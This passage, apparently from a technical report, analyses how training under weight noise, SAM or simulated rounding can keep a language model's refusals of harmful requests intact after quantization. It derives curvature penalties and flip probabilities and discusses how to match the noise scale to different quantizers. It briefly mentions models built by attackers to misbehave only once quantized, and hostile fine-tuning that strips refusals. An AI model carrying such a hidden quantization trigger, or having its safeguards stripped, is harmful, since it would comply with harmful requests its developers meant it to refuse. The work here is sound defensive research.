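A fake quantization step takes one forward and one backward pass, plus the rounding, so it needs about as much compute as a step with noise. *Training with Quantization Noise for Extreme Model Compression* (2020) notes that the straight-through gradient is biased, and more so at stronger compression. To limit the bias, it rounds only a random fraction of the weights at each step. Random noise avoids the problem because ε does not depend on the weight's position between two storable values. But it misses parts of real rounding, such as the clipping of weights outside the storable range, which *RAND* says uniform noise does not model accurately. *QBitOpt* (2023) found no concrete evidence that training with noise beats rounding with a straight-through gradient. Fake quantization's main drawback for refusal is that, unlike noise, it requires the developer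 to choose a quantizer in advance.

Zeroth-order estimation does without the backward pass. It draws a random direction v, measures the loss a small distance β along it in both senses, and estimates the gradient as

g ≈ [L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v.

If the loss is higher on the plus side, the update moves the weights towards the minus side. Each pair of forward passes gives information about only one direction among billions, so the estimate is very noisy and progress is slow. This is one reason Liu and colleagues use zeroth-order steps only after ordinary refusal training. The method was also slower per step in their tests, where ten zeroth-order steps took 152 seconds and 100 ordinary ones took 1,147, but it cut peak memory to about a third.

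| Training method | Passes per update | What changes the weights during the pass | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal fine-tuning | 1 forward, 1 backward | nothing | none |
| Weight noise | 1 forward, 1 backward | random numbers | generating the noise |
| Weight noise with an added clean loss | 2 forward, 2 backward | random numbers, in one pair only | twice the computation, but can run in parallel |
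| SAM | 2 forward, 2 backward | a step towards higher loss | twice the time, and a stored copy of the change |
| Fake quantization | 1 forward, 1 backward | the rounding error of a chosen quantizer | rounding the weights |
| Zeroth-order estimation | 2 forward per direction | random numbers, added and subtracted | many steps, because the estimates are noisy |

### Noise on activations is a different method

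Some safety training adds noise to a model's activations or input token embeddings rather than its weights. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), Gu, Huang and colleagues describe one example, layer-wise adversarial patch training. They find the layers where a small shift in the activations most often turns a refusal into compliance, then fine-tune the model while disturbing the activations at those layers.

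In a layer that multiplies its input x by W, weight noise changes the output to (W + ε)x = Wx + εx. The error εx depends on the input, and the same ε acts on every token of every example in the batch. Activation noise instead gives Wx + z, where z can be drawn separately for each token and need not depend on x. Activation noise is easier to program, because no noise has to be removed from the weights and each example can have its own noise without a second copy of the model.

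Rounding the weights produces an error of the first form, with ε fixed when someone makes the quantized copy, so weight noise more closely imitates the quantized builds that most people download. Activation noise more closely imitates the error when the software also rounds intermediate results, as in the key–value cache that Xu and colleagues compressed. *Starting Positions Matter* (2025) suggests combining random noise on the weights with simulated rounding on the activations when a quantizer will round both.

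## What theory predicts for a model trained under random noise

Training with weight noise lowers the smoothed loss, which is the refusal loss averaged over many copies of the model with random noise added to their weights. When the noise is small, the smoothed loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how sharply the loss curves around the noise-free weights. This penalty is a reason to expect refusals to hold up better after quantization, provided that rounding error affects the model much as noise does.

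### The curvature penalty

For a single draw of noise ε, a Taylor expansion around the clean weights θ gives

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ε · ∇L(θ) + ½ εᵀHε.

The gradient ∇L holds the slope of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the weights move. Averaging over many draws removes the slope term, because each random number is positive as often as negative. For the same reason it removes every product of the noise on two different weights. Only the square of each weight's own noise remains, which averages σ², multiplied by the curvature along that weight:

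L_σ(θ) ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H).

The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, so it adds up the curvature along every weight.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a curvature of 100 along one and 1 along the other. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 × 101, or about 0.5, and nearly all of it comes from the sharply curved weight. Training under noise can lower the smoothed loss by moving to a place where the curvature along that weight is smaller, even if the loss at the exact weights, which is all that ordinary training minimizes, stays the same.

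Only the variance of the noise enters the formula, so uniform and Gaussian noise with the same σ give the same penalty. The penalty grows with the square of σ. The 4-bit rounding step is 17 times the 8-bit step, and noise 17 times stronger makes the penalty 289 times larger. The gap that Liu and colleagues use to measure fragility is approximately equal to this penalty.

Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked the formula on fine-tuned networks by averaging the loss over 100 draws of noise. The curvature term matched the measured increase in loss to within 3 per cent. None of their tests used a refusal loss. The approximation must also fail for strong noise, because it omits all derivatives above the second.

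Wang and Yang apply the same expansion to quantization, with the rounding error in place of ε. They drop the slope term because they assume the model has nearly converged and its gradient is close to zero. That assumption may not hold after a refusal fine-tuning run of 60 updates. It isn't necessary for random noise, because the slope term averages to zero. A quantizer produces one fixed error, so averaging can't remove any slope in the direction of that error.

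### How noisy gradients reduce curvature

A noise-trained model never computes the Hessian, which for billions of weights would be far too large to store. The gradient at the noisy weights carries the information indirectly:

∇L(θ + ε) ≈ ∇L(θ) + Hε + ½ ∇(εᵀHε).

On average, the middle term is zero and the last is (σ²/2) · ∇Tr(H), the gradient of the curvature penalty. Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2024), in *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, proved that steps of this kind, which use only first derivatives, reduce the trace in expectation. Their proof assumes a smooth loss and a starting point close to a set of minima, and their algorithm also removes the part of the noisy gradient that points along the ordinary gradient.

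In any one step, however, the middle term Hε is usually much larger than the term that lowers curvature, and it points in a random direction. This may explain why plain noise training often achieves little. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on three datasets, adding Gaussian noise before each gradient computation raised test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points over ordinary training. Averaging the gradients at θ + ε and θ − ε, which cancels Hε and keeps the curvature term, raised it by 1.4 to 4.9 points. The paired method needs at least twice as much computation, and they also averaged over several draws, so cancellation may not account for the whole gain.

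For refusal, the theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. A run of 60 updates with one noise draw each may be too short to distinguish the small, consistent effect from random variation.

### Random and worst-case changes of the same size

The slope term averages to zero over many noise draws but is rarely zero in a single draw. It is the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's noise times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so its standard deviation is σ‖∇L‖, where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient.

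SAM's change, of length ρ, points straight along the gradient and raises the loss by about ρ‖∇L‖. As Fan and colleagues derive, SAM therefore approximately minimizes

L(θ) + ρ · ‖∇L(θ)‖.

To compare random and worst-case weight changes fairly, both should have the same length. A Gaussian draw over d weights has a length of about σ√d. Setting ρ, the length of the worst-case change, to this value gives a worst-case increase in loss of σ√d · ‖∇L‖, which is √d times the typical effect of the random draw. For a model with 8 billion weights, √d is about 89,000.

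The ratio is so large because a random direction among billions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with the most damaging ones in real models. When they moved Qwen2.5-7B in a random direction, its score for handling harmful requests safely stayed at 100 per cent until the change reached about 0.001 per weight. When they searched for the most damaging direction instead, the models lost their abilities at the smallest step tested.

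The same gap appears in how fast the two methods reduce curvature. Ahn and colleagues show that, for changes of equal length, a sharpness-aware step reduces the trace d times as strongly as a random one. The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean over all d directions, most of which are nearly flat, while the gradient of a single training example points in a direction where the loss on that example is curved.

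SAM's first-order penalty vanishes at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, leaving only smaller curvature effects, while the noise penalty remains. Zhang and colleagues describe SAM's remaining effect as favoring a small largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, meaning less curvature in the single sharpest direction. Ahn and colleagues cite a proof that SAM with stochastic gradients lowers the Hessian's trace, as noise does.

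SAM should therefore defend better than random noise against deliberate attempts to change a behaviour, such as hostile fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues' unlearning results fit this prediction. After three epochs of retraining on 20 hazardous examples, the SAM-trained model still answered 59 per cent of hazardous-knowledge questions wrongly, compared with 42 per cent for the noise-trained model and 37 per cent for a model trained with neither. SAM's advantage may be smaller against ordinary quantization.

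### What the penalty means for a refusal

To keep the algebra short, we assume that a reply can begin only by refusing or complying. For a refusal margin m, the probability of refusing is then p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the refusal loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Noise shifts the margin by about ε · ∇m, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. The shift has mean zero and standard deviation s = σ‖∇m‖, so ‖∇m‖ measures how sensitive the margin is. Putting the shift into the loss and averaging gives

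L_σ ≈ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ · p(1 − p) · σ²‖∇m‖².

This leaves out the curvature of the margin. Training can lower the total by raising the margin m, which shrinks both the ordinary loss and the penalty, or by lowering ‖∇m‖, which shrinks only the penalty. With m = 2 and s = 1, the ordinary loss is 0.127 and the penalty is 0.052, for a total of 0.179. Raising m to 3 cuts the total to 0.071. Halving ‖∇m‖ while keeping m at 2 cuts it to 0.140.

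Ordinary refusal training also rewards a larger margin, and in this example most of the benefit of raising the margin would remain without noise. Only noise training rewards lower sensitivity. This reward is strongest for requests near the boundary between refusing and complying, because p(1 − p) falls quickly as the margin grows. It is about 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so noise adds almost nothing for requests that the model already refuses firmly.

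The formula also applies, with the sign reversed, to harmless requests, where the model should favour answering. If training includes those requests under noise, it pushes their margins away from the boundary, towards answering.

SAM also rewards larger margins and lower sensitivity. Its penalty depends on the length of the average gradient over a batch, so sensitivities that differ between requests partly cancel, while those that many requests share add up. The noise penalty instead averages each request's squared sensitivity, without any cancelling.

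A refusal flips when the shift is larger than the margin. With normally distributed shifts, the chance of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−m / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a margin of 2 and s = 1, about 2.3 per cent of refusals flip. At s = 0.5 the share is 0.003 per cent, and at s = 2 it is 16 per cent. The refusal rate therefore hardly moves while the noise is weak, then falls steeply. This resembles the basins that Chen and colleagues describe, in which scores stay flat up to some distance and then collapse, although the underlying loss rises smoothly. They argue that the flatness is more than a threshold effect, since the wording of replies often changed within the basin while the answers stayed correct.

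*QuantiBias* (2026), a study of how compression changes bias and safety, uses the same formula for quantization. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding step, and therefore s. If rounding error acted like independent noise, halving the margin's sensitivity would be worth about one extra bit of precision. The normal curve approximates the shift well when the shift is a sum of many small contributions. The approximation probably holds even if a small fraction of the weights dominates, because 0.05 per cent of 7 billion weights is still 3.5 million.

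The formula also predicts that firm refusals survive strong compression. *QuantiBias* found that a 27-billion-weight Qwen model refused 97.9 per cent of direct harmful requests at 16 bits per weight and 97.7 per cent at 1.1 bits. This fits the earlier suggestion that the models with large losses had narrow margins to begin with.

### When the error is the same every time

Quantization replaces the random ε with one fixed error e, which shifts each request's margin by e · ∇m. The shifts differ because each request has its own gradient. They may still have a common part, because refusals of many different requests seem to depend on some of the same internal features, as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction suggests. If the error pushes against those features, every margin drops together.

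If a set of harmful requests all have a margin of 2, random noise that shifts the margins with a standard deviation of 1 flips 2.3 per cent of the refusals on average. If a particular rounding error spreads the margins just as much but also lowers all of them by 1.5, the average margin falls to 0.5 and about 31 per cent of the refusals flip. If noise training halves both effects of the rounding error, the average margin is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The average margin is then 2.5 standard deviations from the boundary, and about 0.6 per cent of the refusals flip.

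| Case | Margin before rounding | Shared shift | Spread | Refusals that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, averaged over draws | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Fixed rounding error | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Training halves the shift and the spread | 2 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Training halves only the spread | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Training raises the margin by 1 and changes nothing else | 3 | −1.5 | 1 | 6.7% |

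The numbers are illustrative, but a shared shift of this size is plausible. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), rounding the weights of one decision-making model lowered its margins by an average of 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. A single draw of random noise can also cause a shared shift, but the shift is upward as often as downward. An average over many draws can therefore look reassuring even if some draws would flip a large share of refusals.

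The drop from 31 to 0.6 per cent assumes that rounding acts through the same sensitivities as noise. Noise training lowers ‖∇m‖, the length of the gradient, but the damage from rounding depends on the gradient's component along e. In the example, with 8 billion weights, a component only about 1/60,000 of the gradient's length is enough to cause a shift of −1.5. Training could halve the length and leave that small component unchanged, which gives the 16 per cent in the table. If training instead shrinks the gradient fairly evenly in all directions, the component shrinks too and the assumption holds.

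Unlike random noise, rounding error also depends on the weights. In the 4-bit test model of *Bits or permutations?* (2026), rounding set 16 per cent of the weights to exactly zero, and the error for each of those is the negative of the original weight. Fine-tuning therefore changes the error, so a developer cannot assume that a shared shift measured before refusal training will be the same afterwards.

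Calibrated quantizers depart further from random noise, because they keep errors small where their sample text is sensitive and accept larger ones elsewhere. *QuantiBias* derives a lower limit on the resulting variance of the margin shift,

variance ≥ c · ‖∇m‖² / C,

where c depends on how many bits the quantizer may spend and C measures how strongly the sample text exercises the weights that the margin depends on. If refusal depends on weights that ordinary prose hardly uses, C is small and the shift can be large. Halving ‖∇m‖ through noise training would still divide this limit by four. The derivation assumes an idealized quantizer, and *QuantiBias* suggests that refusals of plainly harmful requests are fairly well covered, since chat text exercises them too.

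At the other extreme, a quantizer could round every weight in whichever direction weakens refusal most. *QuantiBias* gives the largest possible shift as Δ/2 times the sum of the absolute values in ∇m. If those values are all of similar size, this is about 155,000 times the typical shift from uniform random noise in a model with 8 billion weights. Ordinary quantizers don't try to round this way, but as Kaya notes, attackers have built models that misbehave only once quantized.

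Direct tests of the premise give mixed results. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that nearly all flips in reward models, which score replies, occurred where the margin was less than two noise units. In Kaya's tests, however, random errors left refusal unchanged on average, while the real error changed it.

### A guarantee for any change of the weights

Chen and colleagues offer a result that needs no premise about the kind of error. It comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that computer scientists developed to protect image classifiers from tampered images, and it limits the harm from any change of the weights up to a given size. Let S(θ) be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. A model has a basin of size σ if its average score under Gaussian noise of scale σ is nearly as high as its score without noise. Write A for that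 average. If the weights then change from θ to θ′, by any method, the theorem states that

E[S(θ′ + ε)] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) − ‖θ′ − θ‖ / σ ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the length of the change.

The noisy copies of a model form a cloud around its weights, and changing the weights moves the cloud. If it moves by less than σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The average score is then taken over largely the same models, so it cannot fall far, however erratic S is. The limit on the fall allows for the worst case, in which every model that the move brings into the cloud is unsafe.

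If the average score is 0.9 before the change, its lower limit afterwards is 0.61 for a change of length σ and 0.24 for a change of length 2σ. Chen and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 under noise of σ = 0.003, using a statistical test with 100,000 samples. Their appendix gives σ = 0.03 for the same example, so the size of this basin is uncertain by a factor of ten.

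Rounding changes every weight at once. If the typical error per weight is σ, the whole change has length σ√d, or about 89,000σ for 8 billion weights. The limit on the average score is then effectively zero, even though the error on each weight is no larger than the noise the model withstood.

Starting from an average score of 0.9, the theorem guarantees a score of at least one half only if the change is no longer than 1.28σ. With 8 billion weights, the typical error per weight must then be under one 70,000th of σ, or about 0.00000004 at σ = 0.003. Converting a weight of 0.02 from 32-bit to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, typically causes an error of about 0.00004, so the guarantee does not cover even the 16-bit file that developers normally release.

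A larger basin strengthens the guarantee in proportion to σ, and Chen and colleagues report that training under noise enlarges basins. But to cover 4-bit rounding, σ would have to be tens of thousands of times larger than the rounding error, and noise that strong would be much larger than the weights. The guarantee is this weak because it covers every change of a given length, including the most damaging one. It is more useful for fine-tuning that moves the weights a short distance, the use Chen and colleagues had in mind.

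The theorem also concerns the averaged model, with noise added both before and after the weights change, whereas people run the quantized copy without noise. Chen and colleagues split the total loss of performance into the loss from adding noise to the original model and the loss from changing the noisy model's weights. Neither part covers the step from the noisy quantized model to the same model without noise. To benefit from the guarantee, a user would have to add fresh noise to the 4-bit weights before each reply.

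They also give a formula for how far a single noisy copy can fall below the average. The formula relies on a limit to how fast the original, unsmoothed score can change as the weights change, and they acknowledge that no such limit is available for a neural network. The problem is worse for a score that counts safe and unsafe replies, because that score jumps whenever a small weight change turns a refusal into compliance.

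## Matching the noise scale to the rounding error

The curvature penalty is proportional to σ², so noise half as strong as the rounding error gives a quarter of the penalty that matched noise would, and noise twice as strong gives four times that penalty. A developer who knows which quantizer people will use can calculate the σ that disturbs the weights as much, on average, as rounding will.

### From the rounding step to σ

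Round-to-nearest moves a weight by at most half a step, so the error e lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between two storable values, every error in that interval is equally likely. The average error is then zero, and the variance is the average of e² over the interval:

variance = (1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12.

The matching noise scale is the square root of the rounding error's variance, σ = Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. In the earlier example of five weights, the step of 0.05 gives σ = 0.0144. The actual errors have a root-mean-square of 0.0152, so the rule works fairly well even for five weights.

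Analyses of quantization usually also assume that the error on any given weight averages zero and that errors on different weights are uncorrelated, as *KBBQ* (2026) sets out. For a quantizer that makes the same error every time, these assumptions are only a rough description of the errors of many weights taken together. In image models, Xia, Pang and Sabir (2026) point out in *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* that the errors within one channel can have a nonzero average.

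### A group of 64 ordinary weights

The step Δ depends on the range of the group. If a group has 64 normally distributed weights, its range averages about 4.7 standard deviations. Four bits give 15 gaps, so Δ is about 0.31 standard deviations and σ is 0.29 × 0.31, or about 9 per cent of the weights' standard deviation. Eight bits give 255 gaps, so σ falls to about 0.5 per cent.

For a range of k standard deviations and b bits, the matched noise is

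σ = k / (√12 · (2ᵇ − 1))

weight standard deviations. *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026) gives the same expression, squared, for the error variance of ordinary weights. The last column of the table applies it to a group with one extreme weight.

| Bits | Step, in weight standard deviations | Matched σ, ordinary group of 64 | Matched σ, same group with one weight ten standard deviations out |
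|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 19% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 9.0% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 4.4% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.07 | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Larger groups have wider ranges, so their matched noise is larger. At 4 bits it is about 8 per cent for groups of 32, 10 per cent for groups of 128 and 14 per cent if a whole row of 4,096 weights shares one step. Quantizers that place their storable values symmetrically around zero leave some of them unused when the weights are lopsided. According to *Astro* (2026), the step in such a quantizer is the largest absolute weight divided by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, which is 7 at 4 bits. For 64 weights with a bell-shaped distribution, that raises the matched noise to about 11 per cent.

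Real models come close to these figures. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded six models with 1.4 to 32 billion weights to NVFP4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values and groups of 16. The error was about 9.5 per cent of the length of the weights in every model and in untrained copies with random weights, which suggests that the bell curve describes most trained weights well for this purpose.

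### A group with an outlier

If one of the 64 weights lies ten standard deviations above the mean, the range grows from 4.7 to about 12.3 standard deviations. At 4 bits, the matched noise then rises from 9 to 24 per cent, which makes the curvature penalty about seven times larger. The outlier sits at the end of the range and has no rounding error, so the 24 per cent applies only to the other 63 weights. A quantizer centred on zero would have a step of 10/7 of a standard deviation and matched noise of about 41 per cent.

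Some quantizers avoid this by limiting the range and storing any value beyond it as the nearest end value. *QWHA* (2025) found that most errors in a 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B stayed within the normal rounding range, while large outliers often fell outside the quantizer's range and had much larger errors. If the quantizer cut the example's range at five standard deviations, the outlier would have an error of five standard deviations, about 35 times the matched σ for its neighbours. Gaussian noise with that σ would almost never produce such an error, so training with it does not prepare the model for a clipped outlier.

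Small groups limit the damage but don't remove it. *ICQuant* (2025) tested the positions of outliers in Llama 2 7B and found them consistent with an even spread in about 97 per cent of rows. The exception was the output projection of the attention layers, where 62 per cent of rows failed the test. If one weight in a hundred were an outlier and outliers were evenly spread, about 27 per cent of groups of 32 weights would contain at least one, as would 47 per cent of groups of 64 and 92 per cent of groups of 256.

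### One σ for the model, layer, row or group

A single σ for the whole model cannot match the rounding error in every layer, because the rounding step scales with the size of the weights. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 in one layer and 0.005 in another. The σ that matches 4-bit rounding is then 0.0018 in the first layer and 0.00045 in the second. A compromise of 0.0011 is about 60 per cent of the right value for the first layer and about two and a half times the right value for the second.

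Scaling the noise by layer fixes this mismatch. The developer can set the noise scale to 9 per cent of each matrix's standard deviation, or quantize the matrix once and measure the error directly. Khan and T (2026) measured the error in *One Model, Two Precisions* to compare rounding with noise. They drew Gaussian noise with the same root-mean-square size as a 4-bit quantizer's error, using either one variance for each matrix or one for each group of 128 weights.

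Scaling by row also accounts for rows whose weights are larger or smaller than the rest of the matrix. Quantization groups run along rows, so scaling by column fits them less well. Wang and Yang found that row-scaled noise cut the perplexity of a 4-bit OPT-1.3B model from 24.7 to 21.7, while column-scaled noise cut it only to 24.5. With the 5 per cent that Li and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B, the row rule in Flat-LoRA gives noise a little over half the size of 4-bit rounding error and nearly ten times the size of 8-bit error.

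Row scaling still misses outliers. In a row of 4,096 weights, a single weight ten standard deviations out increases the row's norm by only about 1 per cent, so the noise hardly changes. The relative rounding error, however, is 24 per cent in the outlier's group of 64 and 9 per cent in the other 63 groups. Over the whole row, the error is 9.4 per cent. Noise of that size has the right total strength but is spread evenly, so the other weights in the outlier's group get less than half the disturbance that rounding will later cause.

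Scaling by group, with σ at 0.29Δ for each group, matches the noise to the rounding error and adds little computation beyond generating the noise. However, it fits only one group size, and the mismatch at other sizes is worst next to outliers. Group scaling is therefore better when the developer knows the format, and row scaling is a reasonable default otherwise.

### Noise at 8 bits and the precision of the arithmetic

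Matched 8-bit noise is so small that ordinary training arithmetic can round it away. Most training programs run the model in bfloat16 (bf16), which keeps about eight binary digits of each number. In a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the matched 8-bit noise is 0.00011, slightly less than the 0.00012 gap between neighbouring bf16 values near 0.02.

If the program adds this noise to a bf16 weight of 0.02 and stores the result in bf16, about 43 per cent of draws round back to the original value. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values doubles each time the weight doubles in size, so large weights lose more of the noise. At 0.07, about 98 per cent of draws round back. Over the whole layer, storing the weights in bf16 causes an error about a third as large as the 8-bit error. Khan and T measured the combined effect in Qwen3-0.6B. Their simulated 8-bit copy, also stored in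 bf16, gave a different answer from the original on 5.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions, though its accuracy hardly changed.

Converting weights from 32 bits to bf16 discards most of the noise on large weights, even when the noise is added during the conversion, as in Flat-LoRA. The noisy pass therefore needs either to use 32-bit weights or to multiply the noise by the layer's input separately and add the two results at higher precision. The second method works because bf16 stores small numbers with the same relative accuracy as large ones. The problem is minor for noise matched to 4-bit rounding, which is about fifteen times the bf16 spacing near a typical weight. At 8 bits, the extra effort may not be worthwhile for refusal, since 8-bit copies usually lose little of it.

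### Quantizers that break the rule

The Δ²/12 rule describes the error from round-to-nearest quantization. GPTQ and AWQ, which caused the largest losses of refusal in Kadadekar's audit, produce errors with a different structure.

*Provable Post-Training Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded. Each one changes in proportion to the latest rounding error, with a factor calculated from the layer's inputs on the sample text. If two inputs always rise and fall together, an increase in one input's weight can make up for a decrease in the other's.

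Suppose two weights are 0.174 and 0.112, the rounding step is 0.05, and the weights' inputs are always equal on the sample text. Only the sum of the weights then affects the output. GPTQ rounds 0.174 down to 0.150 and adds the missing 0.024 to the other weight, which becomes 0.136 and rounds up to 0.150.

| Method | Stored weights | Errors | Length of the error | Change in the sum | Change in the difference |
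|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 0.150 and 0.100 | −0.024 and −0.012 | 0.027 | −0.036 | −0.012 |
| GPTQ | 0.150 and 0.150 | −0.024 and +0.038 | 0.045 | +0.014 | −0.062 |

GPTQ's errors are larger in the weights but smaller in the output, and one of its weight errors is more than half a step. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) analyses a simplified version of GPTQ in which compensation can shift a weight by up to a full step, and rounding can then move it by up to another half step. Independent noise as large as GPTQ's errors would typically change the sum by 0.045, about three times as much as GPTQ does.

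The last column matters more for refusal. If a harmful request gives the two inputs opposite signs, which never happened on the sample text, the layer's output depends on the difference between the weights. GPTQ then causes about five times as much output error as plain rounding. Noise matched to GPTQ's error can therefore be too strong for text that resembles the sample and too weak for text that does not.

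AWQ divides out its scales after rounding, so a column with scale s has an error of about 0.29Δ/s, where Δ is the step after scaling. In the five-weight example, doubling the largest weight to 0.90 widens the range from 0.75 to 1.20 and the step from 0.05 to 0.08. Dividing by 2 after rounding gives the doubled weight an effective step of 0.04, so its error shrinks by a fifth, while the errors on the other four weights grow by 60 per cent. Matching the noise to these errors requires AWQ's scales, which depend on the sample text.

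The k-quant formats of llama.cpp, including Q4_K_M, fit a scale to each small block of weights instead of calculating it from the largest and smallest weights. A fitted scale can allow a bigger error on one extreme weight to get a finer step for the others. Noise based on the block's range would then be somewhat too strong for most weights and too weak for the extreme one. The number of bits per weight is not a reliable guide to the noise scale either. Kaya found that a Q4_K_M build did not change refusal in one model, although another build with the same number of bits per weight had changed that model's behaviour.

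### Equal error in the weights, different effects on the output

Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, puts these differences into one formula. If rounding changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the expected rise in the loss is approximately

(1 / 2d) · Tr(ΔW · M · ΔWᵀ),

where d is the number of outputs of the layer. The matrix M summarizes the inputs that the layer receives, giving more weight to tokens where the loss is sensitive to the layer's output. For independent noise the formula reduces to (σ²/2) · Tr(M), which has the same form as the curvature penalty. A rounding error of the same length can do less harm than this if it avoids the directions in which M is large, or more if it falls along them.

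GPTQ and AWQ use a simplified M that counts every token of the sample text equally. In Xu's simulations, where tokens differed greatly in importance, GPTQ with the full M had about a third of the excess loss of ordinary GPTQ at 4 bits. Ordinary GPTQ is therefore poor at preserving behaviour that depends on a few important tokens, such as refusal.

The same relative error also harms some models much more than others. Chen, Beyer and colleagues found that rounding with a 9.5 per cent error lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by only 0.43 points on average across six tests. Khan and T rounded Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits in groups of 128, which by the formula gives an error of about 10 per cent, or more where there were outliers. This changed 50.6 per cent of the model's answers and cut its accuracy from 49.5 to 36.8 per cent. With groups of 32, for which the formula gives an error of 8 per cent, 44.0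 per cent of answers changed. The small model was already weak, so many of its answers were probably only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

Training explains part of the large model's tolerance. The same relative error in the weights produced a final error in the hidden states (the model's internal representation of each token) that was 5.5 times larger in a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights than in the trained model. Chen, Beyer and colleagues found that later layers of the trained model partly cancel the errors they receive from earlier ones. Nearly all of this cancelling came from how a layer responds to a disturbed input, and very little from the rounding of its own weights. Random noise should therefore trigger the same cancelling, which suggests that noise of matched size is a fair stand-in for plain rounding in trained models. The remaining error may still affect the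 refusal margin differently.

Software may round the activations as well as the weights. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded only the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and rounded models' next-token probabilities was 0.044. It was 0.039 when they rounded only the activations and 0.080 when they rounded both. Noise matched to the weight error alone would therefore reproduce only about half of the change. If the divergence grows with the square of the noise, raising σ by about a third would give the same total, but the extra noise would match the activation error in size but not in pattern.

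The gap between the two errors can be much larger. In one channel of a 2-bit image classifier, Xia and colleagues converted the activation error into an equivalent weight error, which had a standard deviation of 0.106, compared with 0.0056 for the weight error itself. The converted error also had more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so they added noise to the weights and activations separately. For a developer who expects both to be rounded, adding separate noise is probably better than raising σ.

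### Choosing σ when the quantizer is unknown

The simplest policy is to train for the coarsest format that the developer expects people to use. Noise at 10 per cent of the weights' standard deviation covers the error from plain 4-bit rounding in groups of up to 128 and is about 19 times stronger than the error from 8-bit rounding in groups of 64. Some evidence suggests that one training run can serve several formats. Wang and Yang used one run for both 3-bit and 4-bit copies. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that noise training improved Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B at several bit widths, with the largest gains at the lowest, and did not significantly reduce accuracy at full precision.

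Under this policy, excess noise makes the model worse for everyone who uses it, including people who run the original. The harm grows quickly for very coarse formats, since the matched noise is 19 per cent at 3 bits and about 45 per cent at 2 bits. In Wang and Yang's tests, training slowed when they disturbed more than about 2 per cent of the weights, although LLaMA 2 7B was affected less than the smaller OPT models. Hardening against ordinary quantization would normally disturb all the weights.

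Strong noise may also break the refusals it is meant to protect. In the basin experiments described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B handled harmful requests safely until a random change reached about 0.001 per weight. In a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, noise matched to 4-bit rounding error is 0.0018, above that level. Increasing the noise gradually at the start of training reduces this risk. Xia and colleagues raised theirs steadily from zero to full strength over the first 20 of 120 epochs, which would correspond to the first ten updates of a 60-update refusal run.

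Another policy is to draw a new σ at each step from a range, such as 0.5 to 9 per cent. Many steps then use mild noise, which helps training settle, much as adding a loss at the clean weights does. However, the protection is weaker than the top of the range suggests, because only the average of σ² matters under the curvature approximation. If each doubling of σ is equally likely, the average penalty is less than a fifth of the penalty at 9 per cent, and equals that of a constant σ of just under 4 per cent. The developer can extend the range upwards to compensate, but the strongest draws then exceed any error that the expected quantizers produce.

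To match the rounding error most closely, a developer can simulate several quantizers and pick one at random for each step, either to set the size of the noise or to supply the error itself. This takes little compute for round-to-nearest with different bit widths and group sizes. AWQ and GPTQ need sample text and a pass through the model, so the developer would have to reuse their errors between updates, perhaps recomputing them once per epoch. Xia and colleagues drew their noise from the errors of a simulated quantizer and found that one training run helped with two quantization methods, but only in image models.

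Including a single coarse bit width in the set can add too much noise. If the training steps are split equally among 2-, 4-, 5- and 8-bit rounding, the 2-bit steps account for about 95 per cent of the average penalty. The run is then effectively 2-bit training, with most of its drawbacks. For a model that people will mainly run at 4 bits, it seems better to simulate 4-bit rounding at several group sizes and accept that 2-bit copies will have little protection.

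## Experiments on language ability: noise training followed by quantization

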